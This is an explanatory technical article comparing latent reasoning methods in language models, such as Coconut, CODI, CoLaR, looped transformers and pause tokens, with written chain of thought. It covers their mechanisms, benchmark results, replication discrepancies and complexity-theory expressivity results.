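# When latent reasoning beats written chain of thought, and how to evaluate the two

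## What is latent reasoning, and how does it differ from a written chain of thought?

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model does in its internal vectors, without choosing words between steps. It is an alternative to the written chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning that a model writes as ordinary text before it answers. Most leading reasoning models rely on CoT. Researchers began looking for an alternative partly because writing is slow. The model has to run once for every word or part of a word, and many of these, such as "so" and "the", contribute little to the solution, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Beyond Language*. Some researchers also suspect that a fixed vocabulary is poorly suited to certain kinds of reasoning, such as tracking several possible solution paths at once.

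The two approaches differ at one point in the machinery: what the model feeds back into itself after each step.

### From text to vectors and back

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token inside the network. These vectors have 768 numbers in GPT-2, an old, small model used in much of this research, and 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer small model from Meta.

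A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, passes these embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at a given position and layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position, h, by an output matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, written softmax(Wh). The model then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw. One run from the first layer to the last is a forward pass. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, call the readable tokens the explicit space and the hidden states the latent space. Every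 language model computes in the latent space, but latent reasoning and written chain of thought differ in how often the model must convert its hidden states into tokens.

Engineers fix the number of layers before training, so a model with L layers can do at most L layers' worth of sequential work before it picks its next token, however hard the question is. A longer input adds only parallel work, because K tokens give the model K vectors to work on in each layer (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023, *Think before you speak*). According to theoretical work summarised in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), a transformer that answers at once can solve only highly parallelisable problems. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, it cannot follow a ball under a long series of shuffled cups, because each swap applies to the result of the swap before. Such claims concern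 expressivity, meaning what an architecture can compute for some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting.

CoT lets a model do more sequential computation than its L layers allow in one pass. The model appends each token it picks to the text and runs again, so a result from the top layer re-enters at the bottom and can go through all L layers again. A chain of T tokens gives up to T such passes in sequence. Attention alone cannot do this, because a hidden state in layer 10 can influence later positions only in layer 11 and above. In a standard transformer, the chosen token is the only route from the top layer back to the bottom.

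### Two ways of closing the loop

Latent reasoning opens a second route. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, set the two update rules next to each other. With hₜ for the final hidden state after t inputs and E for the table of embeddings, they come to this:

- Written chain of thought: draw a token xₜ₊₁ from softmax(Whₜ), then use E(xₜ₊₁) as the next input.
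- Latent reasoning: use hₜ itself, or a learned projection of it, as the next input.

A hidden state fed back in this way is called a continuous thought. The term comes from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), the best-known method of this type.

Latent reasoning skips two steps of written chain of thought, choosing a token and looking up its embedding. If a model writes "left" after giving "right" a 40 per cent probability, its next input contains "left" but no record of that probability. A continuous thought can in principle keep both options, which the literature calls superposition. Choosing a discrete token also blocks the error signal that adjusts the network's weights during training, whereas continuous thoughts let the signal travel back through every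 latent step.

Not choosing a token at each step also has drawbacks. With written chains, a developer can use random draws to sample twenty chains for one question and take the majority answer. Coconut makes no random draws between its thoughts, and *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists the same determinism as a limitation of its own method. There is also no token to signal that the reasoning has finished. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that decides when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they used that. The steps are also harder for a person to check because they are vectors instead of sentences.

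### What a token can carry, and what a vector can

A token chosen from a vocabulary of V entries carries at most log₂V bits, or about 17 bits for 128,000 entries. Latent reasoning instead feeds back a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares a token of roughly 15 bits with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits, which is about 2,700 times as many. The same model can have both channels. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so each token carries at most 16 bits, and an internal state of 5,280 numbers at each position.

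These figures are upper limits, not measures of how much information a model actually uses. The 40,960 bits count every distinguishable setting of the vector, including settings that differ only in the last decimal place and that later layers treat as the same. A difference between settings can affect the output only if later layers respond to it.

During training, the model also has to learn to store useful information in the vector. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined Coconut models whose training had collapsed after the number of latent steps increased. The vectors at different steps had become almost identical. Projecting them onto the vocabulary gave mostly numbers and hardly any operators, so the vectors no longer recorded whether to add or subtract, even though they had thousands of bits available.

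Comparing only a single step also overstates the vector's advantage. A written chain of 25 tokens can carry up to 425 bits, and attention also gives each new position access to the hidden states at all earlier ones. This route between positions is as wide as in any latent method. The written chain is narrow only where information returns from the top layer to the bottom as a token.

### Continuous thoughts and how a model learns them

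In Coconut, a special marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. For a set number of rounds, called latent steps, each final hidden state becomes the next input. A second marker then switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer. Each latent step takes one forward pass.

Teaching a model to do this is harder because nobody knows what a good continuous thought looks like, so there is no target to train towards. Hao and colleagues use a curriculum, which removes written steps from the training examples in stages. In the initial stage, the model learns from ordinary written chains. At stage k, k × c continuous thoughts replace the first k written steps, where c is the number of thoughts per written step. The researchers set c to two for school mathematics and one for logic puzzles. By the last stage, no written steps remain. They adapted this schedule from earlier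 work by Yuntian Deng and colleagues, which gradually removed the written steps without replacing them. Without its curriculum, Coconut does no better than a model that answers directly.

Training measures the model's error only on the text that remains after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to reproduce the sentence it replaced. It only has to help the model predict what comes next. Hao and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the model may find a better representation of a step than the human wording. However, the procedure is awkward to run because an example with n thoughts takes n + 1 forward passes, one after another, since each thought depends on the one before it. Ordinary training on written chains processes all the tokens of an example at once.

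### Tying the thoughts to written steps

Other methods keep the loop but change what the model learns from. CODI drops the training stages and trains one model as both teacher and student at the same time. As teacher, the model learns to produce a written chain followed by the answer. As student, it gets the same question, generates six continuous thoughts and learns to produce the answer. Each thought passes through a small extra network before returning as input.

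A third part of the training objective connects the two roles. Shen and colleagues train the student's hidden states to move closer to the teacher's, in every layer, at the colon in "The answer is:", the last position before the answer. Because the colon comes after the whole written chain, the teacher's hidden states there should contain whatever the chain contributed. The individual thoughts have no targets. Shen and colleagues also delete the last written step from the training chains. Otherwise, the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its hidden states at the colon would contain little reasoning for the student to imitate.

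SIM-CoT gives each continuous thought its own training target, the corresponding step of the written solution. A second network, the auxiliary decoder, is trained to generate the k-th step from the k-th thought. Its errors propagate back through the thought into the main model. Wei and colleagues discard the decoder after training, so it doesn't slow the finished model. SIM-CoT is used on top of Coconut or CODI, not in place of them.

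CoLaR (Compressed Latent Reasoning), introduced in *Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025), compresses a written chain of thought. It splits the chain into groups of c tokens, adds up the embeddings in each group and divides the sum by √c. If embedding values have a mean near zero and a variance of σ², dividing by √c keeps the variance of c unrelated embeddings at σ². A plain average would reduce it to σ²/c, making the compressed vectors smaller than the inputs the model was trained on. An added output network, the latent head, then learns to predict the next compressed vector.

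CoLaR feeds this prediction back as input, so the prediction is a continuous thought only in a loose sense. The latent head predicts a mean and a spread, and the model draws the next vector at random from that distribution, which restores the sampling that Coconut and CODI lack. Tan and colleagues use this sampling for a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several latent chains for one question and training makes those that end in a correct answer more likely. Because c varies at random during training, a user can choose afterwards how much the model compresses its reasoning.

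Cui and colleagues sort the four methods by how closely training controls the latent steps. Under weak supervision, used in Coconut and CODI, training shapes the latent steps only through their effect on the text that follows and on the final answer. Under strong supervision, used in SIM-CoT and CoLaR, each latent step has a target that comes from a particular piece of the written solution. All four methods need written solutions for training, and Coconut spends its early stages predicting written steps, so "weak" refers only to how loosely training constrains each latent step.

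### Looped transformers

Each continuous thought takes up a new position after the question, so the sequence gets longer. Chen and colleagues call such methods horizontal, in contrast to vertical methods, which repeat layers at existing positions. Vertical models are called looped transformers or recurrent-depth models.

The example that Geiping and colleagues trained, Huginn, has three parts. A prelude P of two layers turns the input tokens x into vectors e. A core block R of four layers then runs r times, and a coda C of two layers turns the last state into next-token probabilities p:

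- e = P(x)
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
- p = C(sᵣ)

The starting state s₀ is random noise, and each loop of the core block is a latent step. The block receives e at every loop because otherwise the question would enter only at the start and the process could drift away from it. The designers compare this to gradient descent, the standard method of improving a solution by small corrections, which has to use the data at every correction. The model has eight layers, but with 32 loops it computes as if it had 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

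During training, the number of loops varies randomly around 32 so that the model still works when a user asks for more or fewer. To save memory, the error signal travels back through only the last eight loops. The model learns by predicting the next token in its training text, and no loop has a written step as its target, so the method needs no specially prepared solutions. The model still picks a token at the end of every pass, so it can also write a chain of thought, running 32 loops for each token.

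### Pause and filler tokens

A faster way to give a model more computation before it answers is to lengthen the input with meaningless tokens. Goyal and colleagues append copies of a special pause token to the question and ignore the model's outputs at every position before the last pause. With M pauses after a question of K tokens, each layer processes K + M vectors. But the model processes all the pauses in parallel and feeds nothing back, so the number of layers between question and answer stays at L.

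Pfau and colleagues do the same with plain dots. In one of their test problems, the model must decide whether any three tuples in a list add up to zero (modulo 10, digit by digit). Each dot can compute the sum of one pair in one layer, with all pairs handled in parallel, and the next layer can check every pair against the list for a matching third. A solution whose second step depends on the result of the first can't be parallelized this way and needs a loop of some sort. Pfau and colleagues reported that the commercial models of the time gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) finds gains in the newer open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 when the filler comes after the question. Pause and filler tokens are also a natural control for continuous thoughts, because they supply the extra positions without the feedback.

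### One problem, three routes

Tan and colleagues illustrate their data with a word problem. If a set of 7 spoons costs $21, how much would 5 spoons cost at the same price each? The written solution has two steps, 21/7 = 3 and 5 × 3 = 15.

A model using chain of thought writes the first step token by token until its text ends in "21/7 =". The next forward pass computes the quotient, and the model picks "3". That 3 then becomes part of the input, as exact as the 21 and the 7 in the question, so later passes can use all the layers for the multiplication. If the model had picked "4", later passes would have worked from an equally exact but wrong number.

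A Coconut model begins training with the same two written steps. At the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace "21/7 = 3", and the model still has to write "5 × 3 = 15". Predicting the 3 in that line requires the quotient, so training favours thoughts that encode it. By the final stage, only the answer is left as text. Hao and colleagues use six thoughts for every school-mathematics problem, so this one gets six although its two steps account for only four. In an idealised run, the second thought encodes 3, the fourth encodes 15, and the last two add nothing. The pattern is less regular in trained models. When Shen and colleagues projected CODI's thoughts onto the vocabulary, they saw intermediate results with seemingly meaningless thoughts in between. With numbers this small, a model may also learn to do both operations in one forward pass without using the thoughts.

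A looped model adds no positions. It reads the question, runs the core block over it repeatedly, and then produces "15". Early loops might work out the 3 and later loops multiply it by 5, but training does not require them to split the work this way. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which tries to interpret Huginn's hidden states during arithmetic, reports little evidence of such orderly steps but does not rule them out.

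The three routes also differ in how much compute, time and memory they need. CoT needs a forward pass for every token it writes. Coconut needs one for every latent thought, in addition to its slow sequential training. In a looped model, each loop adds latency, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard implementations store attention data for every layer in every loop, so memory use also grows with the number of loops. To justify the extra computation, each method has to improve on the no-CoT baseline, a model that answers immediately without written or latent steps.

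## What do direct comparisons show, and why do they not yield a rule?

The most direct way to compare latent reasoning with written chain of thought is to train the same base model both ways and score both versions on the same questions. Hao and colleagues did this for Coconut in 2024, and later papers copy their scores into new tables.

### The 2024 Coconut results

The base model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Hao and colleagues trained it separately on three datasets.

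GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. In one, John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, and he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches. Each cut costs $100, and the task is to find his yearly cost. The written solution is 4 − 2 = 2, 2/0.5 = 4, 12/4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. Every step after the first needs the result of the previous step. Because the answer could be any number, guessing hardly ever works.

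ProntoQA tests deduction with made-up categories. One question gives 25 statements, such as "Each yumpus is a lorpus" and "Every lorpus is floral", and asks whether it is true that Stella is not floral. Stella is a zumpus, and the model has to go from zumpus through gorpus, rompus, yumpus and lorpus to conclude that Stella is floral and the claim is false.

ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built, uses similar made-up words but has more dead ends. One question asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, so he is a lempus. But every terpus is also a fompus, and following that link leads to a dead end. An average ProsQA problem has 23 names and categories with 36 links between them. Questions in both logic datasets have two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

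| | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-CoT baseline, accuracy | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Written CoT, accuracy | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut, accuracy | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Written CoT, average tokens | 25.0 | 92.5 | 49.4 |
| Coconut, average tokens (each thought counts as one) | 8.2 | 9.0 | 14.2 |

On GSM8K, written chains raised accuracy by 26.4 points over answering immediately, and Coconut achieved two-thirds of that gain. ProntoQA is too easy for comparing the methods, since a model that answers immediately already gets 93.8%.

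Coconut's win over written CoT on ProsQA is weaker evidence for latent reasoning than it looks, because written CoT barely helped the model on this task. CoT scored only 0.8 points higher than answering directly, a difference of four of the 500 test questions, and Hao and colleagues report a spread of ±1.9 points for the CoT score.

The written chains often contained links that were not in the question, or followed real links to the wrong category. In one case the model got stuck and then made up the link "Every yumpus is a rempus". The training examples may be part of the reason, because they contain only the correct route and never show a search that takes a wrong turn and goes back. Current reasoning models do write such searches, so the 77.5% score is weak evidence about them. It is also unclear how much the continuous thoughts contribute, because a version of Coconut with no latent steps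 still scored 95.5% on ProsQA.

Hao and colleagues also tried two larger models on GSM8K. Coconut raised Llama 3.2-3B from 26.0% to 31.7% and Llama 3-8B from 42.2% to 43.6%, while GPT-2 gained 17.6 points. The researchers suggest that switching to latent reasoning is harder for a larger model because it has had so much more training on text. However, the larger models also had one thought per written step instead of two, and fewer rounds of training, so size was not the only difference. Hao and colleagues compared these two models only with the no-CoT baseline, so we don't know how far they fell short of written chains.

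### What later methods claim

Like CODI and SIM-CoT, *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the model is trained. It turns each written solution into an image, runs the image through a vision model, and uses the resulting vectors to guide the latent steps.

Other work mixes written and latent reasoning. *CIRF* (Lee, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of written solutions into reusable types, such as addition or subtraction, and gives each type its own new token. The model then produces a short string of these tokens, often with an intermediate result after each one. Because the model still picks a token at every step, CIRF is closer to a compressed chain of thought than to latent reasoning in the strict sense. *LaTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model begin with latent steps and then switch to an ordinary written chain. The model can attend to the latent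 steps as it writes.

In *BDH-CQ*, Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) instead trained a new looped model for visual puzzles. The table below gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where a comparison lacks that baseline.

| Method | Figures from | Base model | Task | No-CoT | Written CoT | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | Shen and colleagues | GPT-2 | GSM8K | 19.1 | 44.1 | 43.7 |
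| CODI | Shen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 30.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| CODI, re-run | Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | – | – | 13.3 |
| ReGuLaR | Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | – | – | 34.9 |
| CODI, re-run | Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 17.7 | 90.7 | 33.0 |
| CODI, re-run | Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 12.5 | 81.2 | 8.5 |
| SIM-CoT, re-run | Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 17.7 | 90.7 | 25.7 |
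| CIRF | Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 17.7 | 90.7 | 71.2 |
| LaTER, no extra training | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | – | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| LaTER, no extra training | Li and colleagues | OLMo3-32B-Think | MATH-500 | – | 97.6 | 93.6 |
| LaTER, trained | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | – | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| BDH-CQ | Engdahl and colleagues | New model, 150 million parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | – | – | 29.5 |

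### Can latent steps match written arithmetic?

With GPT-2, CODI almost matched written CoT on GSM8K, where Coconut had fallen short. Coconut's shortfall probably came from its training more than from the loop, since CODI uses the same loop and the same number of thoughts. Shen and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 models on three other sets of arithmetic problems, and CODI scored slightly higher than written CoT on each. They attribute this to less overfitting, because CODI's thoughts aren't trained to match exact targets.

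The result did not carry over to a stronger model. With Llama-3.2-1B, CODI trailed written CoT by 6 points on GSM8K and by about 3 to 6 points on the other three sets. But Shen and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 2.7 times over written chains of bare equations and 5.9 times over chains with full sentences.

When other groups re-ran CODI, its scores fell sharply. On a Llama model of the same size, Wang and colleagues got 13.3%, where Shen and colleagues had reported 55.6%. The 13.3% is less than half of what Shen and colleagues' model scored with no reasoning at all. Wang and colleagues ran all the earlier methods in one software framework, froze the base model and trained only small additional matrices. This treats the methods alike, but the shared set-up can still suit some better than others. ReGuLaR scored highest in their comparison, at 34.9%, which is well below the 55.6% first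 reported for CODI.

The ranking of the latent methods changes too. CODI beats Coconut in Shen and colleagues' GPT-2 results but loses to it, 13.3% to 20.5%, in Wang and colleagues' re-run. Lee and colleagues found CODI ahead of Coconut on Qwen3-8B, 33.0% to 27.5%, but behind it on Llama-3.1-8B, 8.5% to 11.5%. They also found that SIM-CoT, which is meant to make Coconut's training more stable, did no better than Coconut on either model.

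### Results at 8 billion parameters and above

Lee and colleagues' experiments are the fullest test of purely latent methods on models of about 8B parameters. Written CoT does far better on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B scores 90.7% with written chains and 33.0% with CODI. (The CODI figure comes from the full results table; the paper's text gives 25.5%.) Pause tokens, which add computation without feeding anything back into the model, reach 32.3%, about the same as CODI. On Llama-3.1-8B, CODI scores below even the model's direct answers.

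Part of the gap may come from the training data. Hao and colleagues and Shen and colleagues trained on about 385,000 GSM8K-style problems whose solutions were short strings of equations. Lee and colleagues had only 7,473 GSM8K problems, with prose solutions that averaged 195 tokens, so five or six latent steps had to replace nearly eight times as much text as in the other two studies. The longer text alone probably doesn't explain the collapse. When Shen and colleagues trained on solutions with full sentences, CODI on the 1B Llama scored 49.7% and written CoT 54.1%, a gap no larger than with equation-only solutions.

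CIRF recovers much of the lost accuracy with a short written output containing intermediate results and tokens for the types of step. It scores 71.2% on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B and takes 0.84 seconds per problem, against 4.83 seconds for full written chains. When Lee and colleagues removed some of the intermediate results but kept the step-type tokens, accuracy fell to 64.7%, and to 54.7% when they removed more. At least for this method, writing out the numbers matters a good deal in arithmetic.

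Results are less consistent outside arithmetic. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that need several unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. CODI beat written CoT on this task with Qwen3-8B (64.5% to 57.5%) but lost with Llama-3.1-8B (53.9% to 69.1%), even though the training sets and experimenters were the same. Some of the CoT scores are also unreliable. On ScienceQA, Qwen3-8B averaged 41.3% with written chains over three runs, with a spread of 28.4 points, but scored 75.0% when it answered immediately. At least one of the written-chain runs must have gone badly wrong.

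Wang and colleagues claim that ReGuLaR beats written CoT outright on a different kind of task, in which a model reads a text code for a molecule and describes the molecule in words. ReGuLaR used one latent step, while the written chains ran to hundreds of tokens. But the solutions that guided ReGuLaR's training included drawings of the molecules, while the CoT model learned from text only. Wang and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair "to some extent", because software produced the drawings from the same information. Even with the same information, though, a drawing can make a ring or a branch obvious when a string of symbols does not. Without the drawings, ReGuLaR was only comparable to written CoT.

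The scoring is another weakness of this result, because it measures how many words and phrases a description shares with a reference text. A description can match most of the reference's wording and still name the wrong chemical group.

### Starting in latent steps and finishing in writing

LaTER is the strongest case for combining latent reasoning with written chain of thought, and its basic version needs no training. At each latent step, a fixed matrix calculated from the model's own input and output tables converts the final hidden state into something close to an ordinary input embedding. The model repeats these steps until its next-token probabilities become very spread out or the most likely token is one that would end the text, and then it starts to write.

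With Qwen3-14B, the method used 16 to 32% fewer tokens on all seven benchmarks, even though Li and colleagues counted each latent step as a token. Accuracy on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, which amounts to one more correct answer out of 30. Li and colleagues also tested different settings of the stopping rule on AIME 2025, so they may have tuned the method to that exam.

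The accuracy gains are largely offset by losses across the whole set of results. Li and colleagues tested three models on seven benchmarks, for 21 comparisons with written CoT. Accuracy rose in nine, fell in nine and stayed the same in three. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose by 3.8 points for Qwen3-14B and fell by 4.0 for OLMo3-32B-Think. Token use fell more consistently, in 19 of the 21 comparisons.

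Li and colleagues also tried a fixed number of latent steps instead of the stopping rule. The best setting, 50 to 60 steps, reached 63.3% on AIME 2025, below ordinary written CoT. Those steps made up about 0.5% of the total of 10,000 to 12,000 tokens. This kind of hybrid does nearly all its reasoning in writing, so its results don't show how well latent steps could work without the written chain.

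The trained version scored 80.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for the original Qwen3-14B, and used 33% fewer tokens. However, it was trained on problems paired with deliberately shortened written solutions, and the original model was not. The ten-point gain therefore combines the effects of the latent steps and the new data, and some of the reduction in tokens may come from the shorter solutions.

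### Models designed to loop

Research on looped language models, such as Huginn and the later Ouro family, has mostly not compared looping with written chain of thought. Engdahl and colleagues describe looping as mainly a way to get more from a given number of parameters and to use more computation at answer time, and they add that extra loops can improve scores on some reasoning benchmarks. But comparing a looped model with one that uses fewer loops, or with a larger ordinary model, doesn't show whether looping is better than writing out the reasoning. Since a looped language model can do both, a proper test would have to vary the number of loops and the written chain separately.

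BDH-CQ, from August 2026, writes no intermediate reasoning. Its test, ARC-AGI-1, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a grey column separates two panels, and the answer marks the cells that are filled in both. BDH-CQ reads the examples one at a time, updating an internal memory as it goes. It then runs a loop over a separate set of vectors before producing the finished grid.

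With two attempts per puzzle, the model solved 118 of the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set, or 29.5%. With one attempt it solved 97. Its score rose with more latent computation, from 21% at low effort to 27% at medium and 29.5% at high. This is good evidence that the latent steps are useful to this model, but it doesn't show that they beat written steps, because Engdahl and colleagues did not train a version that writes its reasoning.

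Engdahl and colleagues compare BDH-CQ with commercial language models instead, and their main claim is about cost. They calculate that BDH-CQ costs $0.0007 per puzzle, compared with $0.040 for GPT 5.6 Luna at its low setting, which scored 34.2%. Luna has to be able to discuss almost any subject, whereas BDH-CQ was trained only on puzzles of this type. The paper also reports a run with the same score, 118 puzzles, that cost $0.00265 per puzzle, nearly four times the $0.0007 figure. Engdahl and colleagues cite an independent audit that reproduced the score, but the auditors are co-authors of the paper.

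In follow-up tests, Engdahl and colleagues made new puzzles in which the model had to order coloured bars by height. It was almost perfect with up to five bars, but got only 29 of 36 outputs right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a further test with eight bars, it got 0 of 24 outputs right when none of the examples had eight bars, and 13 of 24 when one did. So the failure came partly from the examples and partly from the calculation itself. A similar model with written steps might do better with eight bars or fail at the same point.

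### Why the results do not add up to a rule

One proposed rule is that latent reasoning suits exploration and written chains suit exact calculation. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) argue for it with a series of theorems in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*. They set out to explain the results in the Coconut table, where latent reasoning beats written chains on ProsQA but loses to them on GSM8K.

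That table gives the rule little support. The evidence that latent reasoning is better for exploration comes from ProsQA, where written CoT hardly improved on no reasoning at all. On GSM8K, Coconut kept two-thirds of the benefit of written steps, and CODI later kept nearly all of it with the same base model, although Zou and colleagues write that latent reasoning "fails catastrophically" at precise computation. Lee and colleagues' results at 8 billion parameters fit the rule much better, at least for arithmetic, but they are less convincing because the same latent methods did much better under their original training conditions.

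The size of the base model makes these results hard to combine. Latent reasoning comes closest to written CoT in GPT-2, which gets only 44% of GSM8K right with written chains, a low score that is easier to match. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) retrained Coconut on ProsQA, but again used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with a single random seed, so the experiment can't show how much results vary between training runs. Wang and colleagues tested ReGuLaR on mathematics with models of up to 8 billion parameters, but at that size they compared it with other latent methods.

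The studies also have few tasks in common. GSM8K is the main one, but it leaves little room for another method to improve on larger models. Qwen3-14B and OLMo3-32B-Think both score above 92% on it with ordinary written chains. ProsQA, the source of the most striking result for latent reasoning, was not used to test CODI, ReGuLaR, CIRF or LaTER. BDH-CQ shares no tasks with any of them.

Even on the same task, baselines can differ so much that a comparison means little. Lee and colleagues report 34.9% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B with written CoT, while Li and colleagues report 93.4% for Qwen3-14B. The second model is larger, but the output limits also differed. Lee and colleagues stopped the output at 512 tokens, while Li and colleagues allowed more than 38,000, and their model used 3,472 on average. SIM-CoT's 28.9% looks respectable against the lower baseline, which is only 6 points higher.

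The no-CoT baseline varies just as widely. Hao and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B to answer GSM8K questions immediately, and it got 42.2% right. Lee and colleagues only prompted the closely related Llama-3.1-8B to do so, and it got 12.5%. A latent method that scored 30% would easily beat the second baseline but fall well short of the first.

Researchers also mean different things by "better". Hao and colleagues credit Coconut with a better trade-off between accuracy and efficiency on GSM8K, although it gets fewer answers right. Lee and colleagues plot accuracy against seconds, and Engdahl and colleagues plot it against dollars. The choice of measure doesn't matter when accuracy and efficiency both improve, as they do for LaTER with Qwen3-14B on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, LaTER with the same model used 29% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 62.6% to 60.6%. Whether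 that is an improvement depends on whether saving about 1,900 tokens per question is worth the extra wrong answers.

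## What can each method compute in principle?

Expressivity results avoid many of the problems with these experiments because they leave out training. Researchers prove how many written or latent steps a model with the best possible weights would need as the problem grows. The proofs suggest that latent steps have the advantage when a model can work on many parts of a problem at once, and written steps when random choices along the way are useful. This is a different distinction from the one between exploration and exact calculation.

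### Size and depth

The proofs treat a computation as a graph. Each input and each operation is a node, and an arrow leads from every value to the operations that use it. The size of the graph is the number of operations, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of operations in the longest chain where each one needs the result of the one before. Depth measures how long the computation would take if any number of operations could run at the same time.

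Adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions. One person with a calculator does them one after another. A team can add the numbers in pairs to get 32 sums, add those in pairs to get 16, and continue until one total remains. The team still does 63 additions, but it finishes in six rounds because 64 is 2⁶. The team's additions form a balanced tree with size 63, the number of additions, and depth 6, the number of rounds. For 1,024 numbers, the size is 1,023 and the depth is only 10.

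Some computations can't be sped up by doing operations in parallel. The GSM8K problem about John's lawn is a chain of four operations, so its size and depth are both 4. Similarly, if a chain has 63 operations that can't be combined in advance, its size and depth are both 63.

It isn't always obvious whether a problem has to be solved step by step. For example, the team can track a ball under shuffled cups without going through the swaps in order. Two consecutive swaps amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and a helper can work out that rearrangement without knowing where the ball is. The team can therefore combine 64 swaps in a tree of depth 6, then apply the result to the ball's starting position. Depth depends on the method used to solve a problem, so a cleverer method can reduce it.

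### How the two methods work through a graph

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) proves that written CoT can evaluate a graph in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size, while Coconut and looped transformers can do so in a number proportional to its depth. The proofs assume that the graph's size grows at most polynomially with input length and that a reasonably small feed-forward network can carry out each operation.

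For written CoT, the model writes one token per operation, with each operation coming after the ones it depends on. The position encoding normally gives a transformer each token's place in the sequence. Here it also stores which operation comes next and where to find its inputs. Attention heads fetch those inputs from earlier tokens, the feed-forward network computes the result, and the model writes it as the next token. Combining 64 items this way takes 63 written steps.

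For latent reasoning, the hidden state has a slot for every node in the graph. Attention first copies all the inputs into their slots. At each latent step, the feed-forward network applies every operation in the graph at once, each in its own block. A flag next to each slot records whether its value is ready. With 64 items, 32 results are ready after the first round, 16 more after the second, and the final result after the sixth. The same construction works for Coconut.

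The latent model still does all 63 operations. It takes fewer steps because a separate part of its network handles each operation, so the network has to grow with the problem. If the items are shuffles of five cups, which can be in 120 orders, Xu and Sato's formula gives a hidden state of about 15,600 numbers for 64 shuffles and twice as many for 128, compared with 768 in GPT-2. The written version reuses the same part of its network for every operation, so adding more operations of the same kind hardly changes the network it needs.

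### What a limited number of steps can achieve

Complexity theorists sort problems by the circuits that can solve them. A Boolean circuit is a graph of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that operate on 0s and 1s. A threshold circuit also has majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. A problem belongs to the class TCᵏ if threshold circuits can solve it with size polynomial in the input length n and depth at most a constant times (log n)ᵏ.

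In TC⁰, the depth stays the same however long the input gets, while in TC¹ it can grow by a fixed amount each time the input doubles in length, as in the balanced tree. All the TC classes together form NC, the problems parallel computers can solve very quickly. NC lies within P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists expect the TCᵏ classes to keep getting larger as k increases, but nobody has proved it.

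According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰. This is the formal version of the claim that they can't follow a ball through arbitrarily many shuffles.

Xu and Sato show that a model with about (log n)ᵏ latent steps can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while a model with the same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. Both results assume that the hidden state can grow polynomially with the input and that each number in it can have about log n bits.

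To show that (log n)ᵏ latent steps can compute everything in TCᵏ, Xu and Sato evaluate one layer of a TCᵏ circuit's gates per step, as in the construction above. To show that the latent steps can't compute anything more, they convert the model into a circuit. A threshold circuit of constant depth can imitate one run of the transformer block, and a stack of (log n)ᵏ such circuits is itself a TCᵏ circuit.

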